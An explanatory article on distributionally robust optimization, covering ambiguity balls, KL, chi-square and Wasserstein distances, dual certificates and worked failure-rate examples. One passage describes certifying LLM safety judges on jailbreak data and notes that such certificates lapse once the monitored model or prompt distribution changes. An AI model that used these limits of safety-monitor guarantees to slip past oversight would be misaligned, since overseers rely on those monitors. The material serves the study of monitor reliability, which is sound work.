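# Distributionally robust optimization and how far a certified system may drift from its training distribution

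## What a guarantee over a ball of distributions says

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of optimization and statistics for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinarily, an analyst assumes one probability distribution for whatever is unknown, such as next month's demand for a product, and looks for the decision with the best average result. In DRO, the analyst considers a set of distributions, most often all those within some distance of an estimate from data, and judges a decision by its average result under the worst of them. Operations researchers developed the method for problems such as stock-keeping and investment. Machine learning researchers also use it to bound a system's error on cases somewhat unlike its training data. The bound is guaranteed only if the new cases come from a distribution in the set.

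### The ordinary guarantee

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a system does on one case. For a classifier, it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is called 0–1 loss. The *expected loss*, or risk, is the average loss over a probability distribution of cases, so with 0–1 loss it is the probability of an error. The *training distribution*, P, is the source of the training or test data, and the *deployment distribution*, Q, is the distribution of the cases the system handles in use. Any difference between P and Q is a *shift*.

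Nobody observes P directly. A developer has a finite sample from it, and classical statistics deals with the gap between the sample and P. Suppose a developer tests a finished system on 10,000 fresh cases, drawn independently from P, and counts 100 failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expectation, gives with confidence $1-\beta$

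$$\text{risk under } P \;\le\; \text{observed failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases. At 95% confidence that makes a failure rate of at most 2.2%. Q appears nowhere in the formula. The 2.2% applies to the system in use only if Q and P are the same distribution.

More elaborate guarantees have the same limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that read a prompt together with another model's response and classify the pair as safe or unsafe. Its PAC-Bayes bound lets a developer train and certify on the same data, but includes a penalty that grows with the complexity of what the model learned. Lamb and colleagues measured that complexity in bits. They froze an existing safety classifier, trained only a tiny correction to its weights, rounded the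 correction to a few bits per number and compressed the result. For Llama Guard 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, the smallest correction takes about 80 bits.

In the simplest of the bounds that they compare (their headline figures come from a tighter relative), the true risk exceeds the observed risk by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the length of the description in bits, plus a small overhead, times $\log 2$. An 80-bit correction then costs about 1 percentage point on BeaverTails, a public collection with 300,567 labelled training cases, and about 20 points on Egida, which supplied only 792. The best certificate for the error rate, for the judge Qwen3Guard 8B on BeaverTails, came to 16.9% at 95% confidence, against an error of 16.2% on separate test cases. That is very tight. A more usual kind of correction, known as LoRA, takes between 0.8 and 28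 million bits on the same data. It gave a lower test error, around 14%, and a certified bound of 100%, which every classifier satisfies. A bound no lower than the largest possible loss is *vacuous*.

The 16.9% applies only to one distribution of prompts and responses. The monitored model's weights, decoding settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts must all stay as they were at certification. The cases can be arbitrarily hostile (Egida consists of jailbreak attempts), as long as the hostile cases in deployment come from the same source in the same proportions. Lamb and colleagues write that "what is not covered is a change to the distribution itself." An operator who replaces the monitored model with its successor must recompute the certificate on labelled cases from the new model.

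Narrowing the distribution also changes it. The responses in Egida come from a mixture of ten open-weight models, and the certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any one of them. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, a judge could be wrong about every response from one model and 7% of the rest, and its average error would be about 16%, below the best error certificate on Egida, 36.0%.

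### The ball, the radius and the certificate

A guarantee over a ball relaxes the requirement that Q equal P. The analyst first picks a distance $D$ between distributions and a number $\rho$, the *radius*. (For the Wasserstein distance, defined below, the usual letter is $\varepsilon$.) The *ball* is the set of all distributions Q with $D(Q,P) \le \rho$, and P is its centre. Operations researchers, among them Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call any such set of admitted distributions an *ambiguity set*. The *worst-case risk* is the highest expected loss over the ball:

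$$\sup_{Q:\; D(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}].$$

A *certificate* is a proved upper bound on that quantity. Call it C. The guarantee then reads:

*If the deployment distribution Q lies within distance ρ of P, then the expected loss in deployment is at most C.*

All the mathematical work goes into finding C. Once C is known, the conditional is true almost by definition, since no member of a set exceeds the set's maximum. One can prove the whole statement without knowing where the system will be used. The statement stays true when Q lies far outside the ball, but it then gives no bound on the loss.

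Suppose a system fails on exactly 1% of cases drawn from P, and we measure distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if Q lies within 0.05 of P, the system fails on at most 6% of deployment cases. At a radius of 0.99, the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous. Whether 0.05 is a large or small radius depends on facts about Q that the calculation does not use.

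Total variation is one of the *f-divergences*, distances that compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same outcomes. Each takes the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one, applies a convex function $f$ that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the result over P. Setting $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Squared Hellinger distance is also an f-divergence. The *support* of P is the set of outcomes to which P gives positive probability. Any distribution that puts weight outside it is infinitely far from P in KL and chi-square divergence.

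Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the *Wasserstein distance* by picturing two distributions as piles of dirt. In its basic version, it is the smallest average distance the dirt must travel to turn one pile into the other. To calculate it, somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between individual cases.

The choice between the two kinds of distance decides which changes count as small. In a system that sorts photographs, a dirty lens that slightly blurs every picture causes a small change in Wasserstein distance, because each picture moves only a short way. The same blur can cause a large change in f-divergence, because the blurred pictures may have had almost no probability before. If the share of night photographs doubles from 5% to 10%, the f-divergence is small because only the weights change, but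 the Wasserstein distance can be large because 5% of the probability has to move from day pictures to night pictures.

### Training, certifying and allowing for sampling error

People use the same ball for three different jobs, and much confusion about DRO comes from running them together.

The "optimization" in the name refers to training, in which the developer searches possible systems for the one with the lowest worst-case risk. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2019 tutorial, describe this search as a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker picks a decision and an adversary then picks the distribution in the ball that is worst for it. The resulting system's worst-case risk may still be high, because the search only finds the lowest value attainable among the possible systems.

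Certification does not change the system. The analyst fixes the loss, solves only the inner problem of finding the worst average loss inside the ball, and reports the result. This works however the developer trained the system, and many systems trained without regard to robustness could receive a decent certificate. The conditional guarantee above comes from certification, whether or not robust training came first.

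The ball's remaining use is to protect against ignorance of P itself. Here the ball is centred on the *empirical distribution*, which puts equal weight on each observed data point, and it must be large enough to contain P with high probability. The motive is to correct a bias that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The option that scores best on a sample does so partly by luck, so on average its score overstates its true performance. Judging each option by its worst case over the ball counteracts this. Kuhn and colleagues therefore interpret the radius of their Wasserstein ball as "the maximum estimation error against which we seek protection".

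That last use still assumes that deployment cases come from P, as Hoeffding's inequality does, so it does not address shift. The uses differ in what should happen to the radius as data accumulate. If the radius represents sampling error, it should shrink. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes the limit, where the radius falls to zero, the empirical distribution converges on the true one, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. A difference between P and Q does not shrink this way, because a developer with ten million cases from P knows P extremely well but may know almost nothing about Q. A theorem presented as a guarantee of distributional robustness can therefore give no more protection against shift than an ordinary held-out test.

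### From an inventory problem to Wasserstein balls

The usual starting point is a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, in which a newsvendor must order stock before learning the demand. The vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and Scarf asked which order does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for statistical methods that are resistant to outliers.

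In 1973, Soyster proposed dropping probabilities altogether and guarding against the single worst outcome in a set of possible ones. This approach, robust optimization, requires much less of the analyst, but it treats every outcome in the set alike and can be far too cautious. DRO is a middle ground between robust and ordinary optimization. It becomes robust optimization when its set of distributions includes every distribution over the possible outcomes. The system with the 1% failure rate then has a worst-case risk of 100%, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on a case where the system fails.

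For decades researchers mostly followed Scarf and defined their sets by moments, such as means and variances. In 2010 Delage and Ye refined this idea with a set of distributions whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose spread stays below a multiple of the sample covariance. They showed how to choose the two size parameters so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a moment set still includes distributions that the data have made implausible, however much data the analyst collects.

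In 2013 Ben-Tal, den Hertog and three co-authors considered all the distributions within a given f-divergence of a reference distribution, typically the empirical one. These distributions form a ball whose radius is the largest divergence allowed. At radius zero, the ball contains only the reference distribution. Ben-Tal and his co-authors worked with references that have finitely many outcomes and admitted only distributions on those same outcomes, so a ball around an empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the observed data.

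Wasserstein balls are older. Pflug and Wozabal used them in 2007 to choose investment portfolios, though only for problems with finitely many outcomes. Early reformulations for continuous outcomes were non-convex and therefore hard to solve. A 2015 result on logistic regression, and more general results in 2018 by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn and by Zhao and Guan, showed how to rewrite important cases as finite convex problems that standard software can solve. Interest spread from operations research into machine learning, and by 2022 a survey of the field, *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022), ran to 85 pages. It covers the various ways to calibrate the size of the set.

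### What the dispute is about

Few people quarrel with the mathematics. They quarrel about the "if", and in two places. One is the radius: who sets it, and on what evidence? The other is whether the changes that matter most fall inside the ball at all. A system may become more capable. It may gain new *affordances*, which are actions or resources open to it, such as a tool, a permission or internet access. Or it may meet situations that nothing in its data resembles. Five views compete:

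- The radius should cover sampling error and no more, so the amount of data determines it.
- The radius is a stated allowance for shift, which somebody chooses and defends openly, much as an engineer states the load that a bridge will bear.
- Nobody can justify a radius in advance, so the analyst should report the smallest shift that breaks the system and let others judge how likely it is.
- A ball is the wrong shape, because it admits changes that never occur and omits some that do, and the set ought to follow the ways in which shifts actually happen.
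- No ball around the training data contains the dangerous change, whatever its radius.

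## How the worst case over a ball is computed

A ball contains infinitely many distributions, so analysts can't find the worst one by checking each. They instead solve a substitute problem, the *dual*, which has only one or two unknowns. For the balls in common use, the optimal value of the dual equals the worst-case risk. The dual also suits certification, because a poor choice of the unknowns still gives a valid, though looser, upper bound on that risk.

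### Distances between probabilities

Let P give the case $z$ probability $p(z)$, and let Q give it $q(z)$. The ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ is the *weight* of the case. A weight of 2 means that the case is twice as common in deployment as in training. In this notation, an f-divergence is

$$D_f(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)].$$

The common choices of $f$ put very different prices on the same change of weight.

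| Distance | $f(t)$ | Case disappears, $f(0)$ | Twice as common, $f(2)$ | Ten times as common, $f(10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t - t + 1$ | 1 | 0.39 | 14.0 |
| Chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The values in the table are per unit of probability under P. If 1% of cases become ten times as common, this adds 0.81 to the chi-square divergence but only 0.023 to the squared Hellinger distance. A chi-square ball therefore tends to exclude distributions that make rare cases common, while a Hellinger ball admits many of them. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is measured in *nats*. Hellinger radii usually refer to the square root of the quantity in the table, which runs from 0 to 1.

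### From a search over distributions to a search over two numbers

The expected loss under Q is $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$, where $\ell$ is the loss, so finding the worst distribution means finding the weights $w$ that maximize this expectation. The weights must be non-negative, average to 1 under P, and satisfy $\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\rho$.

The trick is to attach a price to each constraint. Let $\lambda\ge 0$ be the price of divergence and let $\eta$ be any real number. For all weights that meet the constraints,

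$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] + \eta\,(1-\mathbb{E}_P[w]) + \lambda\,(\rho-\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]),$$

because the $\eta$ term is zero and the $\lambda$ term is not negative. Collecting the terms that contain $w$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\eta + \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(\ell-\eta) - \lambda f(w)\big].$$

Now drop the constraints on the average and the divergence, and choose the weight of each case separately to make the bracket as large as possible. Dropping constraints can only raise the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound. The largest value of the bracket is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the *convex conjugate* of $f$, a function that textbooks tabulate. Hence

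$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \inf_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\eta+\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lambda f^*\big(\tfrac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the distribution Q. It involves only an average over P, which a developer can estimate from data, and two numbers to tune.

Kuhn and colleagues prove in their 2024 survey that the two sides are equal whenever the radius is positive, the expected loss under P is not minus infinity and $f$ is continuous at 1. For total variation and Hellinger distance, whose balls can include distributions that put some weight outside the support of P, the pair must also satisfy an inequality involving the largest possible loss anywhere. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) follows the same steps to find an investor's lowest expected return, and derives equality from the usual condition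 that some distribution lies strictly inside the ball, which P always does.

### The worst KL shift

For KL divergence, $f^*(s)=e^s-1$, and elementary calculus gives the best $\eta$ for each $\lambda$. Only one number is left:

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The weights that achieve the worst case are

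$$w(z)=\frac{e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt*. Each extra unit of loss multiplies a case's probability by the same factor, $e^{1/\lambda}$, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Cases with equal losses get equal weights, however different they are otherwise.

Suppose that under P, 90% of cases have a loss of 0, 9% have a loss of 1 and 1% have a loss of 5, for an average of 0.14. With $\lambda=2$, the tilt multiplies the odds relative to a zero-loss case by 1.6 for a loss of 1 and by 12 for a loss of 5. Cases with a loss of 1 go from 9% to 12.7%, and those with a loss of 5 go from 1% to 10.4%. The average loss rises to 0.65. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from P is 0.17 nats, and no other distribution within 0.17 nats of P has a higher average loss.

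The tilt has a simple form when the loss is a linear function of normally distributed quantities, a result Kuhn and colleagues credit to Hu and Hong. The worst distribution is also normal, with the same covariance but a shifted mean. The worst-case risk equals the original expected loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations of the loss, so a radius of half a nat raises the expected loss by one standard deviation.

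The KL ball gives no finite bound on risk when losses are heavy-tailed. If the probability of a loss above $x$ falls only like a power of $x$, as it does in common models of financial and insurance losses, then $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, and so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. The adversary can move a small amount of probability to enormous losses and stay inside the ball. This cannot happen with 0–1 loss, but it is a real limitation of the KL ball when losses are measured in money.

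### Small radii

When the ball is small, the weights stay close to 1 and only the curvature of $f$ at that point matters. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the worst distribution in this regime. The adversary changes each outcome's probability in proportion to how far its loss lies above or below the mean. To leading order,

$$\text{worst-case risk} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}{f''(1)}},$$

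with $f''(1)=1$ for KL and 2 for chi-square. The worst case is the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

For chi-square divergence, the proof takes one line. Write $m$ for the mean loss under P. Since $w-1$ averages to zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-m=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-m)]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}\le\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

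This bound holds at every radius. It is exact as long as the weights that achieve it, which rise linearly with the loss, do not become negative for the cases with the lowest losses. It also implies that no distribution within a chi-square radius of 0.04 moves the mean of any measurement by more than a fifth of that measurement's standard deviation under P.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used this argument for training. They centred the ball on $n$ observed losses and shrank its radius in proportion to $1/n$ to protect against sampling error. For losses between fixed limits, they showed that the worst case equals the mean plus the standard deviation term up to an error of order $1/n$, and equals it exactly with high probability once the sample is large enough. They used the ball because mean loss plus a penalty for variance can have many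 local minima even for simple models, which makes it hard to minimize directly. The worst-case risk over the ball is convex in the model's parameters whenever the loss is, so standard methods find its minimum.

At small radii, the added risk grows with the square root of the radius, so quadrupling the radius only doubles the added risk. The first small increase in radius therefore adds the most risk, and each later increase of the same size adds less. Total variation behaves differently because its $f$ has a kink at 1. Under total variation, the adversary moves the share $\rho$ of probability with the lowest losses onto the worst possible outcome, so for 0–1 loss the risk grows in direct proportion to the radius.

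### The 1% example

The 0–1 loss allows a large simplification, which depends on the *data-processing inequality*: summarizing outcomes never increases an f-divergence. Suppose somebody replaces each case by a label, such as "day" or "night". The weight of a label is the average weight of the cases that carry it. Since $f$ is convex, $f$ of an average is at most the average of $f$. Averaging over the labels gives

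$$D_f(\text{labels under } Q,\ \text{labels under } P)\;\le\; D_f(Q,P).$$

Now label every case "failure" or "success". Let the system fail with probability $p$ under P and $q$ under Q. If Q lies in the ball, the inequality implies

$$p\,f\!\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)+(1-p)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big)\le\rho,$$

and the largest $q$ that satisfies this is an upper bound on the failure rate. Some distribution in the ball also reaches it, namely the one that multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and the probability of every success by another. The certificate is therefore exact, and it depends on two numbers, $p$ and $\rho$. The size of the network and the dimension of its inputs are irrelevant.

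For the system that fails on 1% of cases under P, the results are as follows.

| Distance | Radius | Highest failure rate in the ball | Radius at which the bound becomes vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 nats | 8% | 4.6 nats |
| KL | 1 nat | 36% | 4.6 nats |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 4% | 99 |
| Chi-square | 1 | 11% | 99 |
| Hellinger | 0.1 | 6% | 0.95 |
| Hellinger | 0.3 | 25% | 0.95 |
| Hellinger | 0.5 | 54% | 0.95 |
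| Total variation | $r$ | 1% + $r$ | 0.99 |

A reader can check the KL figure by hand. At $q=0.08$ the divergence is $0.08\log 8+0.92\log(0.92/0.99)=0.166-0.067=0.099$, just inside the radius of 0.1. For Hellinger distance $H$, the worst case has the closed formula $q=\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt p+\arccos(1-H^2)\big)$. With $H=0.1$, the two angles are 0.100 and 0.142, so $q=0.057$.

The KL dual gives the same answer, and a poorly chosen $\lambda$ still yields a valid certificate, though a looser one. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is 11.7% for $\lambda=1$, 8.10% for $\lambda=0.5$ and 10.2% for $\lambda=0.3$. The best value, about 0.46, yields 8.05%. The small-radius formula gives 5.4%, which is too low to be a valid certificate here. The formula is accurate only when the weights are close to 1, and the worst distribution gives failures a weight of 8, making them eight times as common.

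KL divergence is not symmetric, so the worst case depends on the order of its arguments. If the ball instead contains every Q with $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le 0.1$, the highest failure rate is about 13%. A statement that a system tolerates "a KL shift of 0.1" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the order.

The test data also leave $p$ uncertain. Since the certificate rises with $p$, the developer can use the upper limit of 2.2% that Hoeffding's inequality gave for 100 failures in 10,000 cases. A KL radius of 0.1 then allows a failure rate of about 11%. This handles sampling error separately, so the radius only has to cover shift.

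For rare failures, the choice of divergence can matter more than the choice of radius. If a system fails once in a million cases under P, a KL radius of 0.1 still allows a failure rate of 1.2%. This system is 10,000 times as reliable as the one in the table, but its certificate is about one-seventh as high. To reach 1.2%, the adversary has to make failures about 12,000 times as common. That fits within the radius because failures have so little probability under P and KL divergence grows only a little faster than the weight. Chi-square divergence grows with the square of the weight, so a chi-square radius of 0.1 gives the same system a certificate of 0.03%.

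The data-processing inequality also limits what a measurement can establish about Q. If the share of night photographs rises from 5% to 10%, Q lies at least 0.021 nats from P. It may lie much further away, since the photographs may have changed in ways that the labels "day" and "night" do not record. Comparing summaries can therefore prove that Q is outside a ball, but not that it is inside.

### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

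Write $\lVert z-z'\rVert$ for the chosen distance between two cases. A *transport plan* states how much probability moves from each point to each other point, such that P ends up as Q. The basic Wasserstein distance, called type-1, is then

$$W_1(Q,P)=\inf_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z-Z'\rVert,$$

where the pair $(Z, Z')$ follows the plan, with $Z$ distributed as Q and $Z'$ as P. The type-2 distance averages the squared distance instead and takes the square root at the end.

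This problem has a dual as well, and Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2019 tutorial, give it a commercial reading. A haulier offers to do the moving, buying dirt at each origin and selling it back at each destination. The owner accepts only if the difference between the two prices never exceeds the cost of carrying the dirt herself. The haulier's highest possible profit equals the owner's lowest possible cost. For the type-1 distance, a single price list $\varphi$ is enough, and the equality becomes the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem:

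$$W_1(Q,P)=\sup_{\varphi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]\big\},$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

The theorem gives a certificate at once. A loss has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then $\ell/L$ is one of the permitted functions, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{whenever } W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon.$$

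Suppose an automatic controller heats a building. A case is the outdoor temperature on one day, and the loss is the money wasted on that day. The waste averages €20 under P and changes by at most €3 per degree. If the deployment distribution lies in the ball of radius 2 degrees around P, the average waste is at most €20 + 2 × €3 = €26.

Within a type-1 ball of that radius, an adversary can, for example, shift every day by 2 degrees or a tenth of the days by 20. In a type-2 ball of the same radius, he can still shift every day by 2 degrees, but only 1% of the days by 20, because the type-2 distance depends on the average squared shift. The type-2 ball lies inside the type-1 ball, so the bound with $L\varepsilon$ holds for both.

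The exact worst case comes from a dual with one unknown, a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\lVert z-z_0\rVert\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

For each case $z_0$, the inner problem is to find the point with the highest loss after subtracting $\gamma$ times its distance from $z_0$. If $\gamma=L$, no other point gives a higher value than $z_0$ itself, so the inner maximum is $\ell(z_0)$ and the formula reduces to the Lipschitz bound. A smaller $\gamma$ can give a better bound, but it requires solving the inner problem for every case.

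How hard the worst case is to compute depends on the loss. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the ball is centred on observed data, Kuhn and colleagues turn the dual into a finite convex program. Finding the worst case over a Wasserstein ball can be easier than checking whether a given distribution belongs to it. Checking requires computing a Wasserstein distance, which is intractable even between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on two points. A developer may therefore be able to compute the certificate but not verify its condition, that the distribution lies in the ball, even when both distributions are fully specified.

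### Error rates and neural networks

The Lipschitz bound is infinite for the 0–1 loss, which is the loss people most often care about. This loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the region where the system fails. Two cases on either side of that edge can be arbitrarily close, so no finite $L$ exists.

The true worst case is finite, since no failure rate exceeds 100%. The adversary moves the correctly handled cases that lie nearest to a failure and stops when the transport budget runs out. If 5% of all cases are handled correctly but lie 0.01 from a failure, a radius of 0.0005 is enough to raise the failure rate from 1% to 6%. If every correctly handled case lies at least 0.5 from the nearest failure, each additional percentage point of failures requires at least 0.005 of the budget, so a radius of 0.05 adds at most 10 points. The certificate therefore depends on how far the system's successes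 lie from its failures, which the error rate does not measure.

A common remedy is to replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp that equals 1 on failures and falls steadily to 0 at distance $d$ from them. The ramp is never below the 0–1 loss and its Lipschitz constant is $1/d$, so its mean plus $\varepsilon/d$ is an upper bound on the error rate anywhere in the ball. To use it, the developer must know how far each case is from the nearest failure or have a bound on how quickly the network's output can change.

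Both are hard to obtain for a neural network. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that resemble no data, so sampling slopes can only give a lower bound. Multiplying the steepest slopes of the layers gives an upper bound. Ten layers with a slope of 2 each give 1,024, but the true constant is usually far lower, because the direction in which one layer stretches its input most is seldom the direction in which the next layer does. In a network of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, the output is linear on each of a huge number of pieces, and computing the exact constant means finding the steepest piece. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved that a closely related problem, finding the change to an input that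 does the most damage, is NP-hard for such networks. In the worst case, the time taken by every known exact method for such a problem grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

For smooth losses, the bound can rely mainly on slopes at the data points instead of the steepest slope anywhere. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) bounds the worst case over a type-2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ by the mean loss, plus $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square slope at the data points, plus a term in $\varepsilon^2$. A steep region far from any data then doesn't increase the main term. The $\varepsilon^2$ term still depends on how fast the slope can change away from the data, so the certificate is good only for small radii.

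### A penalty in place of a radius

The work of Sinha and his co-authors is an early attempt to carry a Wasserstein certificate over to neural networks. They fixed the price $\gamma$ in advance and let the radius come out of the calculation. Their transport cost $c(z,z_0)$ was the squared distance between two inputs, and infinite if the label changed, so the ball contains altered images but no altered labels. The system minimizes the average of

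$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

In each training step, the algorithm takes a training case, uses gradient ascent to find a nearby point where the penalized loss is highest, and updates the network on that point. This took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

The method's conditions prevent gradient ascent from getting stuck on a local peak. The slope of the loss must change by at most $L_{zz}$ per unit of distance, and the penalty must satisfy $\gamma\ge L_{zz}$. Subtracting $\gamma c$ then bends the loss surface downwards everywhere by at least as much as the loss can bend upwards. If $\gamma$ is strictly larger than $L_{zz}$, the resulting surface has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. ReLU networks do not meet the conditions because their slope jumps at every kink, so the experiments used the smoother exponential linear unit. A large penalty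 also means a small radius, so the conditions restrict the guarantee to small shifts.

For losses of limited size, Sinha and colleagues proved that with high probability, and for every radius $\rho$ at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\text{average of }\phi_\gamma\text{ over the training data}+\text{error term}.$$

Here $W_c$ is the transport distance with cost $c$. Apart from the error term, the bound is tight when the radius equals the average cost of the moves that gradient ascent found. The error term accounts for the finite sample and grows with the complexity of the network.

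Experiments tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network. The robust network and networks trained in other ways all classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, but the robust network resisted small adversarial changes better. The certificate stayed above the measured worst-case loss at every radius plotted.

The certificate is weaker than it looks in the plot, which omits the error term. Sinha and colleagues concede that with this term the bound may be too large for security-critical use. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent may have stopped below the true maximum, so the certificate may be too low. The certificate also bounds a smooth loss rather than the error rate. With the usual logarithmic loss, every misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log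 2\approx0.69$, so dividing the certified loss by 0.69 gives an upper bound on the error rate, though a looser one. The method loses its guarantee for large perturbations, where the other training methods did better.

They also proposed a version that avoids the complexity term by centring the ball on a set of test images and applying the dual to those directly. That bound is valid for any network whose inner problem can be solved, but the ball is centred on the test sample rather than on P.

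### What each ball contains

Both families of balls lead to duals with one or two unknowns, but the certificates need different information.

| | f-divergence ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Changes it admits | Cases become more or less common | Cases move to other points |
| What drives the worst case at small radii | How much the loss varies from case to case | How steeply the loss changes around each case |
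| What the developer must know | The losses on cases drawn from P | The loss at points where nobody has data |
| What somebody must choose besides the radius | The function $f$ | The distance between two cases |

Computing an f-divergence certificate requires only a list of losses, so the method works equally well for a language model, a human expert or a system whose inner workings are secret. But a KL or chi-square ball contains only reweightings of what P can already produce. These are the right changes to consider if the failures in deployment come from ordinary cases turning up in new proportions, such as more patients from one hospital.

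A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give probability to cases P never produces. Kuhn and colleagues count this among its main attractions, since the adversary can place a little probability on a disaster missing from the data. But the certificate is then only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of the loss in that new case. Sinha and colleagues assumed that a slightly blurred digit keeps its correct label, which is reasonable. The same assumption can easily be false for a small edit to a sentence, because inserting "not" reverses the meaning.

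Total variation belongs to both families. It is the transport distance that counts every move as 1, however far the case goes. The adversary may therefore move a share $r$ of cases anywhere, including outside the support of P, but gains nothing by keeping a move small.

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius $r$ allows both kinds of change: every case may move a distance of up to $r$, and a share $r$ of the cases may move anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case over this ball in closed form. Suppose the system fails on 1% of cases under P, and a further 4% lie within 0.05 of a failure. At a radius of 0.05, moving those 4% into failure raises the failure rate to 5%, and moving another 5% of cases there from any distance raises it to 10%. Because $r$ is both a distance and a probability, switching from metres to centimetres changes which distributions the ball contains.

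## The view that the radius should cover sampling error

Many operations researchers who use DRO to make decisions from data also use the data to set the radius. They think the ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ of $n$ cases should be just large enough to contain P with a chosen confidence, say 95%, and that this avoids having to guess what the future will look like.

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) compare the ball to a goodness-of-fit test. The ball contains every distribution that could plausibly have produced the observed data, and the radius is the threshold of the test. If P is in the ball, the expected loss under P cannot exceed the worst-case risk. This bound holds for every decision at once, including one the developer picked after studying the same data. Hoeffding's inequality,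 by contrast, requires test cases that played no part in choosing the system, and a planner with thirty past seasons of demand can hardly spare half of them for testing.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, under mild conditions, the certificate and the decision converge as data accumulate to those we would get if we knew P. The conditions exclude some discontinuous losses. In one example, every case under P is exactly 0 and the loss is 1 for any value above 0. The true risk is 0, but at every positive radius the adversary can push every case slightly above 0, so the certificate stays at 100% however much data there is.

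### The radius that contains P

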